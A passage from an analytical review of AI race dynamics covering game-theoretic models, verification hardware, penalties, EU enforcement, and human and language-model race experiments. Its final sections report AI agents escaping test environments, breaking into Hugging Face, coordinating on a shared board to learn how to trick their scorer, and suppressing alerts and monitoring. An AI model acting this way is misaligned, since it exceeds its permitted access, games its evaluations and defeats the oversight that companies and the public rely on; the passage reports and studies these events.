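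Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical parallels. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since many other things also influenced each government's decisions.

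### Checking compliance without revealing capability

The two sets of results are consistent if we distinguish knowing how capable a rival is from knowing whether it is complying. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states have no agreement to comply with and, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, can't respond to what a rival does. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, so they use information to check whether a rival is still pacing. Developers under an agreement therefore need to learn whether the others are keeping to the limits, but preferably little about how good the others' models are.

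A developer's capability and its rate of progress are hard to separate completely, because an inspector who measured capability in January and again in June would know how fast the developer had progressed. A limit on computing power is easier to check without exposing the models, but a developer with better algorithms can advance while staying within the limit.

Safety warnings can also reveal a lab's capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders fix them but also showed rivals how far Anthropic had got. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab deciding whether to publish such evidence. In the model, advanced labs stay silent more often than others because a lab with a valuable lead has more to lose if a rival speeds up.

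A reward for publishing warnings may then also lead rivals to speed up more often. Over a wide range of cases in Ding's model, raising the total benefit of warning by 50% produces 50% more warnings and makes the rival 50% more likely to speed up after each one, so the number of warnings that cause the rival to speed up rises by 125%. Ding finds that warnings still reduce the overall risk if a lab's only motive for warning is to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone.

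### Which agreement gives a cheat the smallest advantage?

Special hardware might let developers prove that they followed an agreed rule without revealing their secrets. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose giving each AI chip a tamper-resistant processor that could prove claims about what the chip has run. Developers would always know what they were disclosing.

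To see when states would keep such an agreement, Aarne and Petrie set the value of mutual cooperation at 1 and the value of winning a race at V. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth V × (1 − d) × w. The agreement is stable as long as this value is below 1.

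With V at 1.5 and d at 10%, a state keeps the agreement unless cheating first would give it more than a 74% chance of winning. Verification works by lowering this chance, w. If the other side detects cheating immediately, it can restart its own programme and w stays near 50%. If each month of undetected cheating adds four percentage points to w, the agreement holds as long as cheating is detected within about six months, or within three if AI research moves twice as fast.

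The 74% depends heavily on the assumptions. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, which leaves inspectors very little time. Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes cheating look less attractive than it probably is, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If defeat were worth 0.5, with V back at 1.5, the limit would be 61%. Greater danger helps, as it did in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With V at 1.5 and defeat worth nothing, no chance of winning is high enough to justify cheating once d exceeds one-third. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/V, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/V.)

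The same condition applies to joining an agreement. A leading state that would win an open race 80% of the time would sign only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%. If it thought the chance was lower, the weaker state would have to offer it concessions.

Aarne and Petrie then compare two kinds of agreement. Under one based on verification, chips report what they run but don't stop a state from breaking the rules. Under one based on a ruleset, the chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires the consent of all or most members. No state can simply leave a ruleset agreement, but if one secretly finds a way around the restrictions, its rivals' chips are still restricted and its own are not. Verification leaves every state able to respond at once, so Aarne and Petrie think it would usually give the first state to cheat a smaller advantage.

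The drawback of verification is that an agreement could collapse overnight into an all-out race, since each side would still have all its computing power. A ruleset would be better if a few hours of cheating could win the race, but Aarne and Petrie considered that implausible in April 2025. Their judgement becomes less secure as AI speeds up AI research, because each day of delay then gives the cheater a larger lead.

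Verification is better at catching large violations than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest dismantling and testing one finished device in every thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would be above 99%. Secretly training a frontier model would take many chips, but stealing a finished model might take only one compromised device, which the tests would miss 99.9% of the time. A state could also claim to have lost some of its chips. To counter this, Aarne and Petrie propose making chips stop working unless they regularly receive new licences, so that the agreement's other members could insist on shutting down any that went missing.

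### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how long a state can cheat on an agreement without verification. Britain's draft would have banned research on biological weapons and allowed on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, as Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

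The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. On either dating, the Soviet Union had already decided to break the convention when it signed.

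The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them run by a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site to check this claim.

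The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union had been violating it for more than 14 years when the director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain in October 1989 and gave the first inside account of the programme. Most of what outsiders know still comes from scientists in Biopreparat. Zilinskas notes that these scientists weren't cleared to know about the highest-level decisions, and that the official documents of the time remain secret.

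Exposure didn't end the Soviet biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg, British and American leaders and officials raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied its existence, though he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, but the talks on access broke down in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

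The leaders who made the promises didn't fully control the programme either. Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev. Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers in charge, but the officers kept their posts. Likewise, a head of government or a chief executive could agree to a pause in good faith, and the people running the project could deceive them. Inspectors who relied on what those leaders told them would be deceived too.

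The United States had also deceived the Soviet Union. After it ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the work was continuing in secret. Officials stopped this in 1971, before the treaty was signed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that the campaign may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the campaign hadn't affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Still, when a state falsely claims to be racing, its rival can use the claim to justify racing and may even race because of it.

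A frontier AI project would probably be harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory, because it needs huge amounts of chips and electricity. But it wouldn't have to stay hidden for nearly as long, because AI advances much faster. After years of secret work, the Soviet biological weapons stockpile still consisted of strains that nobody had genetically modified, and the weapons couldn't reach the continental United States outside Alaska. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with a hazard of 0.9 and a time unit of one year, an AI developer that could hide its progress for eight months would already have reason to cheat.

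## Does punishing defectors keep a race safe?

A developer that catches a rival racing in secret can start racing too, but by then the rival has a lead. The developer could instead try to take away what the rival gained, by slowing it down, fining it or driving off its customers. Whether this works depends on the size of the penalty, the chance of catching the rival, and whether anybody is willing to punish it.

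### A race in which developers copy what works

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model two developers that compete over many rounds. In each round a developer either follows safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost it c and keep its speed at 1. Skipping them costs nothing and raises its speed to s. The developers divide a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a developer's payoff for one round is:

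| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4/2 − 1 = 1 | 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 | 4/2 = 2 |

(The human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) faced the same four payoffs.)

If both developers have promised to be safe, one that breaks the promise gets 2.4 per round instead of 1. The extra 1.4 comes from saving 1 on precautions and taking 0.4 more of the market. To deter cheating, a fine must therefore exceed 1.4 if every cheat pays it, or 2.8 if inspectors catch only half of all cheating. The model's own penalty takes away a developer's earnings for the round if others find out that it was unsafe. A cheating developer would lose 2.4, so this penalty is enough only if the chance of discovery is above 58%.

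These figures leave out the prize and the risk of disaster. The first developer to complete W steps wins a prize B, and developers that finish together split it. A winner that always skipped precautions then loses everything it has earned with some probability, the disaster risk. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, two safe developers each earn 50 per round from the prize. A lone racer takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per round. At a disaster risk of 60%, the average payoffs per round are:

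| | Rival is always safe | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always race** | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer now gains about 10 per round by cheating, so if half of all cheating is detected, the fine must exceed about 20 to deter it, seven times as much as before.

Developers in this model don't calculate their best strategy. They belong to a population of 100 and sometimes compare their results with another member's. The better the other one is doing, the more likely they are to copy it, with probability

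1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff)).

With β at 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more than it does 73% of the time, and one that earns 10 less 27% of the time. Now and then a developer also tries a strategy at random. Over time, this produces three zones:

| Disaster risk | Better for the developers | What spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Everyone races | Racing |
| 33% to 78% | Everyone is safe | Racing |
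| Above 78% | Everyone is safe | Safety |

Penalties are useful only in the middle zone, between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). In the upper part of that zone, above about 67%, a developer no longer gains by cheating on a safe rival, so the race is an assurance game. Racing still spreads there because a safe developer does so badly against a racer.

Threatening to race in return doesn't help in Han and colleagues' model. They tried a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Against a racer, it falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so the racer still takes the whole prize. A grim trigger, which races forever once the rival has raced, fails for the same reason. Grim triggers work in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms there earn profits throughout the race, and a firm that is slightly behind loses only slightly more.

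Adding developers widens the middle zone, since a single racer can take the prize from everyone else. A longer race can remove the need for a fine. If the number of rounds, W, is a million instead of 100, the prize adds almost nothing per round. At a 60% risk, cheating on a safe rival is then worth 0.97 per round, less than the 1 from staying safe.

### Slowing the racer down

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers that punish. A punisher always acts safely, but after a round in which its rival acted unsafely, it reduces the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α. For example, it might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate with it.

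Their payoffs give the following results when a punisher meets a racer at a 60% disaster risk. The last column shows how high the risk must be for punishing to spread more easily than racing.

| s_α | s_β | Punisher's speed | Racer's speed | Punisher gets | Racer gets | Punishing wins out at a risk above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 61 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 72 | 2 | 0% |
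| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 22 | 62% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Stopped | Stopped | −1 | 0 | 35% |

When s_α is 0.3 and s_β is 1, the punisher ends up faster than the racer and wins the prize. When both are 1, the punisher stops and the racer still wins, but it takes 198 rounds instead of 67. The delay cuts the racer's prize from 150 per round to about 51, which is enough to make cheating on a punisher a bad idea.

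Punishment can therefore work even if it hurts the punisher as much as the racer. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the punisher much less than the target.

Punishment that does little harm to the punisher and a lot to the target can also leave developers worse off. At a disaster risk of 10%, two racers would get 69 each per round, and two safe developers 51. But with s_α at 0.3 and s_β at 1, a punisher gets 72 against a racer, so punishing spreads until everyone is safe and gets 51. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

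The model provides only a weak argument against punishing frontier developers. It counts only the developers' own earnings, and the worst a disaster can do is wipe those out. It also measures earnings per round, so at low risk two developers who race earn more than two who don't, mainly because they split the same prize sooner. Measured over the whole race, their earnings are higher only when the disaster risk is below 1%. The case against strict punishment thus depends on how much is gained by finishing a third sooner. That might be a lot for a medical scanner, but for a system that could kill people outside the race, the model leaves out the harm to them.

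Developers can also reward a safe rival, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. This raises the rival's speed by s_β and lowers the rewarder's by s_α. Rewarding spreads more easily than racing when the risk is above

1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

With s_α at 0.3 and s_β at 1, that threshold is 62%, but punishment with the same values works at any risk. Han and colleagues found that rewards did better than punishment only when they set the giver back a lot and were very effective, as with s_α at 1.5 and s_β at 3. Rewarders also stay rare, because safe developers that accept rewards without giving any earn more.

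Unlike punishment, rewards don't discourage racing when the risk is low, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when the risk is unknown. They think punishment may be better once the risk is known to be high. This is sensible advice for technologies whose failures are small enough to learn from. But if the first failure could be a catastrophe, waiting for proof of high risk before punishing anyone may be a worse mistake than discouraging some low-risk racing.

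Another option is to divide the prize more evenly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races and mentions profit-sharing as an alternative. If the winner had to give the loser a fifth of the prize, cheating on a safe rival at a 60% risk would be worth 49 instead of 61, less than the 51 from joint safety. The dilemma would become an assurance game, and joint safety would not depend on catching cheats.

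### Punishing only those who signed

Punishers cause over-regulation because they slow every developer that races, even when the risk is low. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that break a promise. Before a race, two developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement binds them only if both accept. If one then cheats, the other can punish it. A developer that openly refuses to sign isn't punished, but it can't exploit a safe rival, because the other developer will race too.

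A developer facing a rival that follows this policy has three choices. Leaving aside a small cost of signing, they are worth:

| Choice | 10% disaster risk | 60% disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sign, so both race | 69 | 31 |
| Sign and stay safe | 51 | 51 |
| Sign and cheat, with s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign and cheat, with s_α = 1 and s_β = 1 | 49 | 22 |

Developers do best by refusing to make a promise when the risk is low and by making and keeping one when the risk is high, so a regulator using the scheme doesn't need to know the risk.

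The results for the whole population match this. Open racers dominate at low risk, and punishers take over in the first part of the middle zone. At higher risks, most developers are safe without signing anything. With s_α at 0.3, the agreements removed the over-regulation that punishment alone had caused. With s_α at 1, the agreements reduced the large amount of racing that punishment alone had left in the middle zone, though some developers that signed and cheated survived.

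Han and colleagues got similar results when an outside institution did the punishing and the other developer gave up nothing. Reducing the institution's s_β from 1 to 0.5 made the agreements less effective in the middle zone.

Developers need to know the risk, even if the regulator may not. With these numbers, a developer should sign if it thinks the risk is above about 34%. If it believes the risk is 20% when it is really 60%, it expects a payoff of 62 from open racing and refuses to sign, but its true expected payoff is 31. Even a developer with an accurate estimate will refuse too often if it ignores the harm to everyone else.

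*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) acknowledges that these models cover only the extremes of safe and unsafe behaviour. Real signatories could also cheat a little, by dropping one test or shortening another.

### Do some developers matter more than others?

In the models above, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed about 1,000 developers in networks where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. When every developer had four neighbours on a grid, little changed. In scale-free networks, where a few developers have many links and most have few, racing became much less common in the middle zone, though it didn't disappear.

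Hubs matter because their earnings add up over all their links, which makes them attractive to copy. At a 60% risk, a racing hub earns 61 from each safe neighbour, but only 31 after that neighbour copies it. A safe hub still earns 51 from each neighbour that copies it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, most of the benefit disappeared.

Making some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected, sharply reduced racing in the middle zone and more gradually reduced useful racing in the low-risk zone. In a very long race, converting only the best-connected developer usually made the whole population safe, even where racing would have been better for the developers.

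This suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential companies. But the handful of frontier developers nearly all compete with one another, so their race looks more like the original model. The network results probably apply better to the many smaller companies that copy the leaders.

### Who would do the punishing?

A punisher in these models faces only one rival, so nobody else can punish a cheat, but when there are more developers, each can leave the punishing to the others. Suppose that stopping a cheat adds 2 to the payoff of every other developer, and that acting takes 1 from the payoff of each developer that does it. If two developers could act, there is an equilibrium in which each decides at random whether to act, and neither does a quarter of the time. With four developers, nobody acts 40% of the time, and with ten, 46%.

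Punishers may not last. As long as nobody cheats, safe developers that never punish do as well as punishers, so punishers can dwindle by chance. Racing then becomes advantageous again. In the middle zone, Han and colleagues found a cycle in which racers replaced safe developers, punishers replaced racers, and safe developers that didn't punish replaced punishers.

Governments can pay regulators to punish defectors, but they have to get the incentives right. In the model in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), strict regulators spend resources and benefit only if they catch a developer breaking the rules. If they deter every developer, they get no benefit from being strict and have a reason to relax.

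Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, warn of a similar problem with paying private regulators a bounty for each violation they catch. Companies would probably learn to adjust their behaviour to the regulators' effort, which would discourage regulators from developing better tests. Bova and colleagues would instead pay regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

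A developer that is already racing can't deter the leader by threatening to race. Fudenberg and Koh describe a strategy in which the firm behind always races, while the firm ahead stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold. If the leader went further, the follower couldn't punish it by racing faster.

Direct penalties may also be too weak. If skipping precautions tripled a racer's speed, a penalty of s_β = 1 would slow it only from 3 to 2, while the punisher would move at 0.7. At a 60% risk, the racer would still get about 82 per round by cheating, compared with 51 from joint safety. Stopping it would take a larger penalty from someone it depends on, such as a chip supplier or a government. But the supplier or government may also depend on the leading racer, and a government may fear that punishing its own leading company would let another country take the lead.

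A false accusation can end an agreement that both developers are keeping. Suppose each of two safe developers has a 1% chance per round of wrongly appearing to have cheated, and either would respond to apparent cheating by racing forever. Their agreement then has only a 13% chance of lasting 100 rounds, compared with 82% if the error rate is 0.1%. A mistaken penalty does much less damage if it lasts only one round, as in the model of Han and colleagues.

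Errors also make fines less effective. If inspectors catch half of all cheating but also fine safe developers 10% of the time, the fine must exceed 3.5 instead of 2.8. Safe developers would then lose 0.35 per round on average, about a third of what they earn before the prize.

Some developers might knowingly make false accusations. With s_α at 0.3 and s_β at 1, a developer that could keep punishing a safe rival would halt it and win the whole prize, getting about 73 per round instead of 51. Han and colleagues mention that developers might interfere with competitors for selfish reasons, for instance with cyberattacks, but in their model only safe developers punish, and only after real violations. An agreement between actual rivals would need a third party to decide whether a violation had happened.

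### Which penalties do AI developers face now?

**Fines and market bans.** On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

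By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the investigation the first test of those rules and raised the question of whether they cover models that escape from a testing environment.

A 3% fine would be too small to deter cheating in the example above. It would take 0.07 from a cheat that earned 2.4 in a round, about a fortieth of the penalty needed to deter cheating if 50% of it is detected. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) also lists ordering a model's withdrawal among the AI Office's powers, which could cost the cheat much more. If Europe provided a quarter of its sales, the cheat would lose 0.6 per round, which is still less than the 1.4 it gains.

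Violations can also be hard to detect. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who handles the AI Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, 高 reports. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers. If tips raised the chance of detection from 50% to 80%, the fine needed in the example would fall from 2.8 to 1.75.

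American export rules already limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. This can slow a developer down, so it resembles a large s_β. But the restrictions depend mainly on where a company is based, so a Chinese developer can't escape them by taking more precautions. For the restrictions to punish defection, a government would have to restore access to developers that complied.

Customers could punish an unsafe developer by leaving, which would cost it contracts and damage its reputation. Clear cases are hard to identify because customers may also leave over price or quality and needn't say why. Customers also need to know which developers are unsafe. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes earlier modelling in which safe development depended on users trusting developers only when regulators were effective, and adds journalists and other commentators as a source of information.

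Bad publicity may have had some effect after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ordered it to take these steps, though it may have been trying to prevent lawsuits as well as repair its reputation.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He alleges that the company's safety promises are deceptive and that its practices are a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

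Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Taking back profits is a weak deterrent unless detection is certain. If a cheating developer had a 50% chance of getting caught and losing the whole gain of 1.4, it would still gain 0.7 on average.

The deception claim is similar to punishing only those who signed, since a company that promises nothing can't break its word. In the model of Han and colleagues, a developer that refuses to sign does worse because its rival races too. But a real company could reduce its legal risk by promising less, and its rivals might not respond.

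The suit could also discourage companies from disclosing their own safety problems. Boone notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If such reports help prosecutors, other companies may publish fewer of them, which would make cheating harder to detect.

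## How do people and AI agents behave in race games?

The models of punishment above assume that developers copy whichever strategy earns more. The Anh Han, who led most of that work, and Elias Fernández Domingos have since had people play much the same race game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they report that players reacted surprisingly little to the risk and a good deal to their rival's last move.

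### A race between two people

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person ran a company and raced against one other person, under these rules:

- In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe development (1 step) and unsafe development (1.5 steps), with the same payoffs per round as in Han and colleagues' model.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After that, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine.
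- The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. If the players are level, they split the prize.
- A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player was unsafe. The loser never faces a setback.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If players do the same thing in every round, their average payoffs for the whole race are:

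| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both race | Racing alone | Safe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, racing is better whatever the rival does, and two racers earn slightly more than two safe players. The other two rows are assurance games. At 60%, a player should play safe if it is at least 68% sure its rival will too. At 90%, it only needs to be about 3% sure.

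Players can also change course during the race. Against a rival that is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the prize. In a nine-round race, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group. Domingos and Han therefore compared four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with a safe move and the other with an unsafe one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports how much unsafe play this model predicts.

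| Maximum risk | Strategy the model favours | Predicted unsafe play | Observed unsafe play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always unsafe | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | Open unsafe, then copy | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | Open safe, then copy | 2% | 56% |

The model predicts that raising the risk from 60% to 90% should almost end the racing. In the experiment, it made no visible difference, and the data are hard to reconcile with a true difference in racing of even ten percentage points. People raced somewhat more when the risk was 10%, but Domingos and Han ran the three groups on different dates, so even that comparison isn't fully randomised.

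Domingos and Han preregistered only the forecast that people would race less at 90% than at 60%, and they built the four-strategy version of the model after that forecast had failed. They also had to add a lot of noise to bring it close to the observed rates. In the best-fitting version, a player has only a 62% chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 units more.

People's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, didn't predict racing, although Domingos and Han had also expected it to. The best predictor was the rival's last move. The odds that a player raced were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just raced. Someone who would otherwise race half the time would then race about 70% of the time. People who raced in the first round also raced more later, though this link was weaker once the analysis included the rival's moves.

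The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being one step further ahead lowered the odds of racing by about a quarter, but only when both players had played safe in the previous round. When the player had just raced and the rival hadn't, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that ignored these combinations, position had little effect.

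Domingos and Han hadn't planned any of these analyses of moves and positions, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect, because a rival's last move is partly a response to the player's own earlier moves. If the effect is real, a single unsafe move can set off a run of them, but a visible safe move makes another more likely, which would help developers that can show each other restraint.

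### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues ran the game in 2026 with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People were near the middle, at 56%.

The models also responded to risk in different ways:

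| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 raced almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at the higher risks, which in each case gives the highest payoff if both copies do the same thing. GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but it behaves differently. The rival's last move was the most useful predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it was little help in predicting either OpenAI model. A conditional promise can only influence a player that reacts to its rival, so a developer would gain little by making one to an opponent like GPT-5-nano.

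Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither pattern supports a simple rule that more competitors mean more racing. However, adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and the team ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

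It is tempting to read Claude Opus 5's choices as shrewd strategy. Pham and colleagues warn against this because a model can return a valid move without following the game. They put 685 test questions to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with these results:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the final result | 53% |
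| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

A player that can't say who is ahead isn't reacting to being ahead, even if its moves make it look that way. Qwen wasn't one of the seven models. The larger ones would probably do much better on these questions, but that is a guess because the study didn't give them the same test.

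Wording also affected play when the rules stayed the same. Qwen played unsafe between none and about a third of the time, depending on the story around the game. When Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story changed the model's moves only when P meant safe.

Telling a model what kind of executive it was playing had the largest effect. In every model tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company could therefore make a cautious agent reckless by editing a sentence, so the agent's record in such games is a poor guide to what the company will do.

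### When players could make agreements

In both experiments, players could watch each other but not talk. In Intelligence Rising, the role-playing exercise mentioned earlier, players could negotiate, sign agreements and break them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues review 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 included people who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to. The games show how informed people expected a race to go before the events of 2026.

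The players, usually 8 to 12, formed four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. In each turn, every team chose up to two policies and divided its research effort without knowing what the others had chosen. A team could keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decided what happened.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count how often coordination formed. They describe it as hard, and as something that usually happened only when a government imposed it by taking over companies or forming partnerships with them. Three things tended to break it:

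- **Secrecy.** Teams broke their promises in private, as described earlier, and stealing trained models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games.
- **Lateness.** States often began to negotiate only near the end, and under that pressure they usually failed to find terms that suited both.
- **Haste.** When they did sign something at the last minute, defections often followed, and then cyberattacks or military conflict.

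Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and then signed treaties with strong verification. Even then, a dice roll usually decided whether the AI was safe.

Players formed alliances much more readily than they reached agreements. American companies typically sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. These alliances didn't settle the race peacefully, because the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

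This weakly supports the view that allies are easy to find and promises are hard to keep. The game gave every company a home country, so the blocs were partly formed before play began. The three facilitators also designed the game, judged the moves and wrote the paper, and only 17 of the 43 games had written records.

### Why did 700 AI agents join an attack?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left a much fuller record of how a group grows. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines their messages and written reasoning. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to do in isolation from each other, and some were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack.

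Many of the four in ten agents that didn't join apparently weren't on the board at the time of the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined, although some may have helped only briefly. The share that had joined was about 20% until one agent confirmed that a first way into Hugging Face's systems worked, and then it rose within hours.

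Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer for their exercises worked, so that they could trick it. Others hoped to find solutions to their own tasks, or to obtain passwords and computers that the group could share. Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help "peers". The agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment.

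This rush looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, in which each agent that joins leads the next to join. But the first success also made the attack look more useful, so an agent might have joined even if it had seen no others do so. The record isn't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

The agents also weren't rivals. One agent's passing score took nothing from another, and every new participant could find something that helped the rest. Most of the activity came from a single model, and another accounted for roughly 5%. When 700 copies of nearly the same system join an attack, it is more like one disposition repeated 700 times than 700 separate decisions. Companies that compete for customers, or states that fear each other, would have far more reason not to join.

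Some agents did cooperate when it hurt their own work. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little computing budget left to gather information for the others at the risk of failing their own tasks. One recruiter urged an agent to "please honor commit". Several agents wrecked or ended their own runs this way. But the agent that had first proposed one kind of risky test was not bound to go through with it. It removed its own version minutes before it was due to submit its work, because it judged the danger to its task greater than the benefit.

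These explanations come from the agents' own written reasoning, which may leave out the real reasons for their behavior. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable.

### An experiment that varies both

We can't tell from these studies whether commitments or adherents matter more. The people and models in the race experiments couldn't make binding commitments or recruit anyone. In the role-playing games, alliances and agreements changed together, and the agents at OpenAI were already on the same side. Domingos and Han list commitment among the things to test next, but a fair comparison would also have to vary the number of adherents.

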